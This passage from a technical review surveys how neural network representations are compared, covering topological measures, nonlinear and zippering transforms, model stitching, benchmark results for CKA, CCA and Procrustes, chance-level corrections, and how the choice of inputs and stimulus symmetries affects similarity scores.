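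Lin and Kriegeskorte found similar results when identifying layers across ten copies of a convolutional network. Topological and geometric summaries did equally well when the distances had little noise, but geometric summaries did better with more noise. They conclude that topology should not generally replace geometry. Topology can also hide relevant differences. For example, a representation of line orientation may form a closed loop whether or not it encodes horizontal and vertical lines more precisely than others.

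*Representation topology divergence* (RTD) measures how differently two sets of points connect as the scale grows. A simpler version, RTD-lite, considers only connected pieces. It uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points. If w and v are the two distance matrices,

RTD-lite(w, v) = MST(w) − MST(min(w, v)),

where MST is the total length of the tree and min takes the smaller of each pair of distances. The tree has length 8.32 for the rhombus and 12.73 for the square. No distance in the rhombus exceeds its counterpart in the square, so the minimum matrix is that of the rhombus. The divergence is 0 from rhombus to square and 4.40 from square to rhombus, and the usual symmetric score is their average, 2.20.

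Doubling both sets of activations doubles this score, and the score can also grow with the number of inputs. Wang and Hu therefore propose a score between −1 and 1 that compares the order in which groups of inputs merge. They report that their topological measures detect changes in convolutional networks that geometric measures miss.

The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes earlier tests of RTD on two image classifiers. RTD between a network in training and its final version fell over time. It also distinguished layers and correlated with how often trained models disagreed in their predictions. These results show that RTD responds to real differences between networks. But a measure of ordinary distances would probably also fall as a network approached its final state, so the fall during training isn't evidence for topology in particular.

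### What a nonlinear class has to exclude

Some nonlinear differences are still worth ignoring. Suppose one network encodes the brightness of four images as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and another encodes it as 0, 1, 2 and 3. The second code is the logarithm of the first, so both contain the same variable, but their correlation is only 0.82 and their linear CKA is 0.68. Curved codes can be even further from linear. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols as a sum of vectors. Each vector's direction identifies a symbol, and its order of magnitude gives the symbol's position.

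A class of transformations that allows compression can still keep many representations distinct. The continuous, strictly increasing, invertible functions from the real line to itself, applied to each unit separately, form a group that preserves the order of the inputs along every unit. If the second network had encoded the four images as 0, 2, 1 and 3, no member of the group would match its encoding to the first network's.

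A measure that ignores both rotations and arbitrary increasing transformations of single units can't distinguish any two representations of a finite set of inputs, as long as both keep the inputs distinct. Rotations and changes of gain already generate every invertible linear map. Applying an increasing function to one coordinate between two linear maps can then move each point by its own chosen amount along a common direction. A few such moves can carry any n distinct points to any other n distinct points.

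Limiting the complexity of the permitted maps avoids treating every pair of representations as the same, but the maps then no longer form a group, because applying two of them in a row can exceed the limit. Two four-layer maps make an eight-layer map, just as two 10-degree rotations can make a 20-degree rotation. The same happens if we limit how much a map may stretch distances, or require it to be a small network built from the original activation function. These families of maps can still give a useful score, but two representations then count as the same only if a map within the limit relates them, so the analyst has to state the limit and the new inputs on which the map must work.

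A match under a class of nonlinear maps is informative only if some pair of representations would fail to match under that class. Before interpreting a match, an analyst can choose a pair that should not match and run the same fitting procedure on it. For the sentence task, an untrained Pythia model should not have matched the name-completion algorithm, but the reversible networks matched them perfectly.

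## Can experiments settle which transformations to allow?

One way to choose a class of maps by experiment is to collect pairs of representations that should match and pairs that should not, then find a class that separates the two kinds of pair. Researchers have taken such pairs from populations of similar individuals, networks stitched together, and models trained to differ in known ways.

### Maps between members of a population

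Different mice have different neurons, but a given brain area presumably does much the same work in each. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, use the differences between animals to decide what a comparison should ignore. Their inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of functions that can predict one animal's responses from another's, within one brain area, as accurately as possible. A class is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of the other, as permutations are a proper subset of linear maps. To test a model of the brain, they fit maps from this class in both directions between the model and the brain, as they would between two animals.

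Nobody can search every possible class, so Thobani and colleagues compared several familiar ones on two criteria. One is accuracy, the share of variance that the maps explain in the same area of another subject on held-out inputs. The other is separation between areas. For each recording, let a be its average dissimilarity to recordings of the same area in other subjects, and b its average dissimilarity to recordings of other areas. The silhouette score is

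s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

Suppose a very flexible class gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, so s is 0.5. A very strict class might give a = 0.7 and b = 0.9, so s is only 0.22, because the measured differences are large between two subjects' versions of one area as well as between areas. For a class with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, s would be 0.75.

Thobani and colleagues first tested artificial networks, training copies of a convolutional model of mouse visual cortex that differed only in random seed and data order. They replaced each unit's ReLU with a softplus activation function, ln(1 + eᶻ), and then added random noise to imitate the variability of real neurons. Linear maps predicted one copy from another very well before each softplus but only moderately well after it, especially in the middle layers. Thobani and colleagues call this alternation zippering.

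A single unit shows why the activation function has this effect. Suppose its pre-activation is z in one network and 2z in the other. When z is −1, 0 and 1, the activations are 0.31, 0.69 and 1.31 in the first network and 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 in the second. No straight line relates these two lists, although the pre-activations are proportional. The *zippering transform* therefore undoes the activation function σ, applies a fitted linear map A, and applies σ again:

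h′ = σ(Aσ⁻¹(h)).

When A is invertible, these maps form a group, because applying the map for A and then the map for B gives the map for BA. This group is isomorphic to the group of invertible linear maps and acts on the values before the nonlinearity. It allows nonlinear relations between activations and, when there are more inputs than units, does not make every pair of representations equivalent. The activation function must be invertible, which rules out ReLU.

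In the simulated population, the zippering transform was substantially more accurate than linear regression. A seven-layer network trained on a million responses did little better, so the transform was probably close to the highest accuracy possible. The transform also had the best silhouette score. Soft matching, which pairs individual units, was the least accurate and separated layers poorly because it often failed to match a layer with its counterpart. The seven-layer network made different layers look too similar, but it still separated them slightly better than linear regression did.

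The activation function of real neurons is unknown, so Thobani and colleagues approximated it. They rescaled the source responses with a power function to make them closer to normally distributed, and used an exponential function for the output. In recordings from six brain areas of 31 mice, this version predicted a held-out mouse better than linear regression, and soft matching again did worst. In human fMRI data from seven visual areas, ridge regression did best on both criteria. Zippering was almost as accurate but did not improve on it, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to show the effect of the activation function. Stricter regressions that favour a few non-zero weights did worse than ridge regression.

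These results are stronger evidence against strict classes than against flexible ones. The human dataset had too few images to train a flexible network, so the case against flexible maps comes mainly from the simulation. The mouse data put soft matching at a disadvantage, because a probe records only a small sample of neurons and may miss a neuron's counterpart in another animal.

Khosla and Williams found that linear prediction of brain responses gave convolutional networks and transformers similar scores, while soft matching separated them. Thobani and colleagues repeated the comparison with ridge regression in both directions, which separated the models more strongly than soft matching did. The earlier result therefore doesn't show that the class of linear transformations is too large, since predicting in only one direction may have hidden the difference.

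The method assumes that researchers already know which recordings come from the same area, although Thobani and colleagues hope to learn the areas from larger datasets. It also assumes that the population varies in the right ways, and they acknowledge that variation between random seeds may not resemble the sources of variation between brains. Strictness alone can't always rank two classes. For example, neither the class of linear maps nor the class of zippering maps contains the other, so the choice between them depends on the two criteria. Thobani and colleagues suspect that an even better class would restrict A to respect the axes that subjects share.

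### Choosing the maps in a stitched network

Stitching makes the choice of maps explicit. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, join the early layers r of one network to the late layers of another network A through a map s from a chosen family S. The stitching penalty is the lowest loss that any s in S achieves, minus A's original loss. If S is a group and g belongs to it, replacing r by g∘r leaves the penalty unchanged, because the maps s∘g, for all s in S, are exactly the maps in S.

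Bansal and colleagues use an example with shuffled pixels to argue that orthogonal transformations may be the wrong family. A convolutional layer has several channels, each with one activation per image position. Shuffling the positions in the same way for every image only reorders the columns of the representation matrix, so CKA, CCA and even one-to-one matching give the original and shuffled representations a perfect similarity score. But the shuffle changes the output of the next convolution, because that layer combines activations from neighbouring positions.

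They therefore stitch convolutional networks with 1×1 convolutions, which apply the same linear map to the channels at every position and can't move activations between positions. With 64 channels and 32 × 32 positions, such a map has 4,096 weights, whereas a general linear map between all 65,536 units would have about 4.3 billion. This restriction fits the earlier analysis of function-preserving symmetries. Because a convolution uses the same weights everywhere, the next layer can compensate for a reordering of channels but not for an arbitrary reordering of positions. The group of all permutations of units is therefore too large for a convolutional layer and has to be restricted to permutations of channels.

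Stitching maps need not be invertible, so they can also discard units that the later layers don't use. For example, adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer would lower its CKA with the original, but a stitching map can discard those units. Bansal and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on labels with one trained mostly without them. CKA between corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, yet stitching lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. As a control, they stitched in an untrained network, which lowered accuracy greatly, especially at later layers.

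Godfrey and colleagues used stitching to test whether the symmetries of ReLU account for the differences between trained networks. If two networks differ only by those symmetries, a map that permutes and rescales channels can join them without reducing accuracy. They stitched 32 pairs of small convolutional networks, each about 91 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10. Arbitrary affine maps of the channels nearly preserved this accuracy. Maps that only permute and rescale channels reduced it clearly more, though by less than about 10 percentage points at every layer but one.

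Much of the difference between these networks is therefore in the order and scaling of their units. Low-rank linear maps did worse than the ReLU group despite having more continuous parameters, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the group's success. The remaining gap suggests that the networks also mix features differently, though part of it may come from the difficulty of finding the best permutation. In a separate experiment on leaky ReLU networks, stitching penalties were similar across negative slopes other than 1. This agrees with the calculation that the group is the same for all those slopes.

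### When stitching succeeds for the wrong reason

A low penalty doesn't show that the stitching map reproduced the representation the later layers normally receive. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues found in *Model Stitching* (2023) that distant layers of small ResNets can be compatible if the source layer comes later in its network than the receiving layer does in its own. They suspected that the maps were producing different activations that happened to lead to the right answers.

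Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this explanation with ResNets and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They stitched layers within one network and checked whether each layer was most compatible with itself. When they trained the affine maps to minimise the task loss, this held for 64 per cent of ResNet layers and 24 per cent of transformer layers. Under CKA, Procrustes and projection-weighted CCA, every layer was most similar to itself. A detector could often distinguish the stitched activations almost perfectly from those the receiving layers normally get.

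Fitting the same affine maps by least squares to the receiving network's own activations fixed the problem, making every layer most compatible with itself. Which representations seem alike therefore depends on the objective used to fit the maps as well as the family of maps allowed. Balogh and Jelasity still accept failure under the task loss as evidence that two representations are functionally different.

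More recent work confirms that successful stitching is weak evidence of similarity. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* reports that classifiers with very different biases can be stitched together, as can the clustered noise described earlier. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such results to standard stitching ignoring the models' own invariances. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) finds that large vision models can be stitched reliably with suitable training, and that the stitched models improve on baseline performance. If this improvement comes from complementary knowledge, as the paper suggests, successful stitching reflects a difference between the two models as well as a similarity.

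### Tests on models with known differences

Another approach is to build models whose similarity we think we know and check which measures agree. The ReSi benchmark, by Klabunde and colleagues, has six tests. Two compare similarity scores with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions between models trained from different seeds. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of models trained with different amounts of label noise, misleading shortcuts or data augmentation. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

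The table averages their example results for a graph network, BERT and a ResNet-18. Higher is better for all the scores. For layers of equal width, the eigenspace overlap score is essentially the mean squared canonical correlation.

| Test | Matched correlation (permutation, gains) | Procrustes (orthogonal, isotropic scaling) | Linear CKA (orthogonal, isotropic scaling) | Eigenspace overlap (all invertible linear) |
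|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.19 | −0.20 |
| Prediction difference | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Random labels | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Shortcuts | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Augmentation | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Layer distance | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The rotation-invariant measures do best on every test but the last. But CKA beats Procrustes by 0.20 on random labels, even though both are invariant to the same transformations. GULP is invariant to rotations but not to stretches, yet its results on the first five tests are within 0.1 of the eigenspace overlap score's, presumably because its ridge penalty was small. So the invariance group alone can't explain these results.

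A cleaner comparison is between two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they normalise the overall scale. For the graph network, the version that ignores scale had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in predictions, against −0.18 for the version that keeps scale. For BERT, the version that keeps scale was better at separating models trained on random labels, scoring 0.86 against 0.49. So even the choice of whether to ignore isotropic scaling depends on the model and the test.

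Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets. They trained a linear readout on each model's activations and measured how similarly the readouts classified images, including which mistakes they made. They correlated this behavioural similarity with each measure of representational similarity. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for CKA and 0.53 for RSA, but only 0.30 for linear prediction and 0.22 for CCA.

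This is weaker support than it looks for ignoring rotations and nothing larger, because the test is biased towards that choice. Readouts trained by plain gradient descent or with a ridge penalty are unaffected by rotations but sensitive to stretches. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a particular kind of readout, and that a sparse one could make individual units matter more. Too few inputs may also have hurt CCA's results, since some of these models have 4,096 units in the layer before the output.

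Other criteria favour other groups. In the same study, soft matching was the best measure at separating convolutional networks from transformers, although the two architectures hardly differed in behaviour. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) scores measures by how well they separate model families. RSA scored highest (3.95) and soft matching second (3.59), ahead of Procrustes (3.03) and linear prediction (2.02).

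Balogh and Jelasity repeated Ding and colleagues' tests on image classifiers. For vision transformers trained on ImageNet, projection-weighted CCA was best at tracking the damage from deleting components, with a rank correlation of 0.95 against 0.75 for CKA. When the representations came from different layers and random seeds, CKA did better, with 0.86 against 0.60 for projection-weighted CCA.

### What the experimenter decides beforehand

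All these experiments start from a judgement about which differences matter. Khaous and Wisniewski note that there is no external criterion for a good similarity score, so researchers can check a measure only against controls internal to the comparison. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. Their test works with any measure, and they say the choice of measure reflects the user's preference about which features should match. Variation between brains can therefore show how similar a model must be to a brain, but only after someone has chosen a measure.

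A reference population can hide the differences under study. The hundred copies of BERT fine-tuned from different seeds would make a natural population, but a class of maps fitted to them would remove as many of the differences between copies as possible. A researcher who wants to explain why the copies differ so much on misleading sentence pairs needs a measure that detects those differences.

The initial judgement that two mice's visual areas should match doesn't determine which maps will match them, though. Some researchers expected stricter classes to be better at separating areas, but Thobani and colleagues found the reverse. Researchers can also test a class on data that played no part in its design. The idea of accounting for the activation function came from simulated networks and could have failed in animals. It improved predictions between mice but not between people.

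## What can be concluded from a similarity score?

The invariance group alone doesn't determine what a similarity score means. Some conclusions carry over from one group to another, and some scores are high even for unrelated networks. The score also depends on the choice of inputs, which stay the same under any group that acts on the activations.

### Carrying a conclusion from one group to another

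Suppose a group G contains a smaller group H, and let d_G(X, Y) be the smallest value of ‖X − YT‖ over all T in G. Then

d_G(X, Y) ≤ d_H(X, Y),

because the search over G includes every alignment in H.

Two networks that are similar under the smaller group are therefore also similar under the larger one. If they are close after the best reordering of their units, they are at least as close after the best rotation. It also follows that networks far apart under the larger group are far apart under the smaller one. The rhombus X and the network W are 4.7 apart after the best rotation, so no reordering can bring them closer than that.

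The rule applies to distances computed on the same inputs, and looser alignments need more inputs before the distance settles. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* shows this in convolutional networks. When the alignment could rotate all channels and image positions together, the distance was still rising at 10,000 images. When it could rotate only the channels, the distance settled with fewer images.

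Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, extend this ordering to comparisons made without fitting an alignment. They call one test stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. If two networks have the same distances between inputs, the order of those distances is also the same, and so are every input's nearest neighbours. Neither implication has to hold in reverse. These implications hold for exact agreement on the same inputs, but a score of 0.9 on one test doesn't guarantee any particular score on another.

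### Why 0.9 in CKA is not 0.9 in CCA

CCA can give a higher or lower score than CKA, even though it ignores more transformations. It gave a higher score for the stretched rhombus (1 versus 0.78) and a lower one for the two networks that shared only their high-variance direction (0.50 versus 0.99).

The inequality doesn't apply here because CKA and CCA compare different tables. CCA first whitens the activations, then finds the best rotation. The whitening gives CCA its larger invariance group, but also changes the distance itself. Only a perfect CKA score carries over to CCA. If CKA is 1, the representations differ only by a rotation and isotropic scaling, so CCA is also 1.

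In Harvey and colleagues' terms, a CKA of 0.9 measures agreement between linear readouts whose weights are heavily penalized, while a CCA of 0.9 measures agreement between linear readouts whose weights are not penalized.

The two measures also have different chance levels. Suppose we shuffle the rows of one table, so that each input's activations in one network are paired with those of a random input in the other. The expected value of linear CKA is then

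√(R_X R_Y) / (n − 1),

where R is the participation ratio of a layer's variances, roughly the number of directions over which its activations spread. Whitening makes all the variances equal, so R becomes the number of units p, and the formula gives the chance level of CCA, p/(n − 1). With 1,001 inputs and two 500-unit layers whose participation ratios are 20, chance is 0.02 for CKA and 0.50 for CCA.

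Subtracting the score expected by chance doesn't make scores from different measures interchangeable, because the measures still weight directions differently. Gröger and colleagues therefore compare how each measure's score changes with model capability, rather than comparing scores across measures.

If network A is similar to B and B is similar to C, A and C can still have a much lower similarity score. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so a score of 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees. If both pairs score 0.9, the angle between A and C could be twice that, which gives a CKA of only 0.62. One minus the cosine can also violate the triangle inequality. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* reports violations for about 10 per cent of 100,000 sampled pairs of networks when the dissimilarity was one minus the cosine of the best alignment. Using the angle itself removes these violations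 because angles obey the triangle inequality.

### Matching the group to the question

The table gives an invariance group and a baseline for each of four common research questions. Each baseline uses the same measure as the comparison and repeats any fitting.

| Question | Suitable group | What a high score supports | What it leaves open | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could another network's next layer get the same information? | invertible linear maps | linear readouts with unrestricted weights can recover much the same quantities | whether small weights are enough; whether either network uses the information | CCA after shuffling one network's inputs |
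| Do the same neurons recur? | permutations, positive per-unit scaling | many units have a counterpart in the other network | what the units do; whether the output depends on them | matched correlation after a random rotation of one network |
| Are the inputs related in the same way? | orthogonal transformations, isotropic scaling | the main pattern of distances between inputs agrees | individual units; directions with little variance | CKA or Procrustes distance after shuffling one network's inputs |
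| Did the networks learn the same function? | function-preserving symmetries of the layer | the networks have similar activations on the way to their outputs | whether the outputs agree | the same score against a network trained on a different task |

If the next layer already has fixed weights, stitching is a more direct test of the first question.

The third question can have a different answer for distances than for neighbours. Shi and colleagues prove this for a simplified model of contrastive learning, in which networks learn which inputs occur together. As the training data grow, two training objectives come to order distances the same way, but a squared distance D under one objective becomes 2(1 − exp(−D/2t)) under the other, where t is a parameter of the first objective. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. Every input has the same nearest neighbours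 under both objectives, but CKA stays below 1. Several of the theory's predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet its assumptions, so the proof doesn't establish that this usually happens in practice.

Representational similarity alone can't establish whether two networks produce similar outputs. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer explains the difference. However, similar outputs don't imply similar representations. A measure for comparing outputs must not ignore permutations of the classes, because otherwise a classifier that always answers "cat" would match one that always answers "dog". The result also depends on the test inputs, since two networks may agree on easy inputs and disagree on unusual ones.

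### Shuffled inputs and rotated axes

Shuffling the inputs destroys any relation between the two networks, so it gives the score expected from unrelated representations. This baseline is too weak for the question about neurons, because a shared geometry alone can make units respond similarly. The random rotation used by Khosla and Williams controls for shared geometry.

Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which is not true of frames from the same video clip because they resemble one another. Gröger and colleagues note that such data need restricted shuffles that preserve the dependence within groups.

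The baseline has to repeat any selection of layers. If a researcher reports the best score among 400 pairs of layers, the baseline should also use the best of the 400 scores from each shuffle. Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to vision and language models.

Shi and colleagues found that the correction can distort a trend, because the layers with the highest chance level may differ from those with the highest real score. Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.5 and its highest chance level is 0.1, while a large model's values are 0.6 and 0.4. Rescaling so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1 gives 0.44 for the small model and 0.33 for the large one, which reverses their order. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 with model size into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at mid-depth or at the end of the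 network, the trend in corrected CKA kept its original sign. It is therefore still an open question whether global geometries converge. However, fixing the layers doesn't always prevent a reversal, because the chance level at those layers can still rise much faster than the score. A debiased version of CKA largely avoids the problem, since its expected value after shuffling is zero for every pair of layers.

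### What the choice of inputs can change

Khaous and Wisniewski measured the effect of the inputs in a case with an independent standard. The standard was a two-dimensional acoustic map that places each vowel by the frequencies of its two lowest resonances. They used RSA to compare the distances between vowel categories on this map with those in 27 representations of speech. Each row of a representation matrix was the average over all recordings of one vowel category.

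Pre-trained speech and audio models had a median score of 0.90 across fifteen languages, but simple spectral features, which involve no learning, reached 0.85. Untrained networks reached 0.50. The study's main quantity was the gap between the pre-trained models and the spectral features.

To test how much this gap depended on the categories, they drew 500 random subsets of the 28 English vowel categories at each of six sizes. Two random sets of five categories differed by 0.146 on average, compared with a gap of 0.0545. Using 28 categories instead of five changed the average gap by only 0.005, so the choice of categories mattered more than their number. Restricting the draws to sets about as spread out as those of real languages removed a fifth of the variation, but the remaining variation was still twice the size of the gap.

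Other decisions about the inputs affected some models' scores more than others'. Merging the 28 categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average, but those of the six strongest by only 0.03. For Polish, changing the minimum length of a vowel recording narrowed the gap from −0.047 to −0.002.

Five categories is a severe test, because RSA then has only ten distances to correlate. The ranking of the sixteen trained and spectral representations was much more stable with more categories. The average rank correlation between two random sets of categories was 0.31 with five categories and 0.84 with fourteen. But some languages have only about five vowels, so sets this small can arise in practice.

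Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that the choice of inputs matters more than the choice of similarity measure. Their evidence supports this for RSA, CKA and Procrustes, which all ignore rotations. They didn't test a measure that ignores only permutations or one that ignores every invertible linear map, so the study doesn't show that the inputs matter more than the choice of invariance group.

The number of inputs can also change what a score measures. Ten nearest neighbours are about the closest 1 per cent of 1,024 inputs but only the closest 0.001 per cent of a million. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in neighbour overlap on larger datasets to this finer scale. In their experiments, overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

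### When relabelling the inputs preserves the task

Two networks can also be equivalent in a way that involves the rows of the representation matrix. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* considers tasks in which rotating the input rotates the correct answer.

In the simplest case, four ReLU neurons encode a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the input, or zero if that cosine is negative. The first neuron's preferred direction, φ, is arbitrary. The table shows the activations for two values of φ.

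| Input | φ = 0° | φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

A linear readout can recover the input exactly from either code. Subtracting neuron 3's response from neuron 1's gives the input's component along neuron 1's preferred direction, because max(0, c) − max(0, −c) = c. Neurons 2 and 4 give the perpendicular component the same way. The readout then rotates these two components by φ.

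The geometries differ, though. The inner product between the activations for neighbouring inputs is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 in the first code and 0.5 in the second. CKA between the two codes is 0.82. Even an invertible linear map can't match the two codes. In the second code, the activations for 0° and 180° have the same sum as those for 90° and 270°. A linear map would preserve this equality, but it doesn't hold in the first code.

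The equivalence holds for every task that respects the rotation. Let h be the original code, f a readout and t(x) the correct answer. Rotating the code by g gives h(g⁻¹x), and we rotate the readout's answer to match. The average loss is then the average over x of

ℓ(t(x), g f(h(g⁻¹x))).

We now substitute x = gx′. If all directions are equally common, averaging over x′ is the same as averaging over x. The task commutes with the rotation, so t(gx′) = g t(x′). The loss doesn't change when the answer and the prediction rotate together, so the expression becomes the average of ℓ(t(x′), f(h(x′))), which is the original loss.

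The choice of inputs can hide the difference between the codes. If we move all four inputs by 22.5 degrees, neighbouring inputs have an inner product of 0.35 in both codes and CKA is 1. With inputs spread evenly around the whole circle, CKA is 0.94.

The geometry depends less on φ when there are more neurons of the same width. The similarity between neighbouring inputs can vary by 0.50 with four neurons but only 0.10 with eight. Training can undo this benefit. In one experiment, noisy gradient descent aligned 15 neurons along just four directions.

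The effect also appeared in 1,000 small networks trained to reconstruct rotated copies of a single handwritten character. CKA between two networks fell as the difference in their offsets grew (correlation −0.91), while the offset had no clear relation to reconstruction error. This is strong evidence for the effect in a dataset with an exact rotational symmetry. Natural photographs lack that symmetry because upright objects are more common than upside-down ones, and many tasks depend on orientation.

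A researcher could make a measure ignore these differences by also searching over rotations of the inputs, but would need to know the symmetry in advance. The differences can also matter to someone studying individual neurons, because each of the four inputs activates one neuron at φ = 0° but two at 45°.

### Making a vague claim explicit

Consider the claim "Vision and language models are converging on the same representation." It doesn't say which differences count, which inputs the models processed or how similar unrelated models would look. Gröger and colleagues' results on 204 pairs of models support a narrower version:

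On 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, more capable language models share more of each item's ten nearest neighbours with vision models. Each language model is compared with each vision model at their best-matching pair of layers. Rotations, isotropic scaling and any other change that keeps each item's neighbours the same do not affect the score. The trend remains after correction for the best score from the same search over layers with images and captions paired at random.
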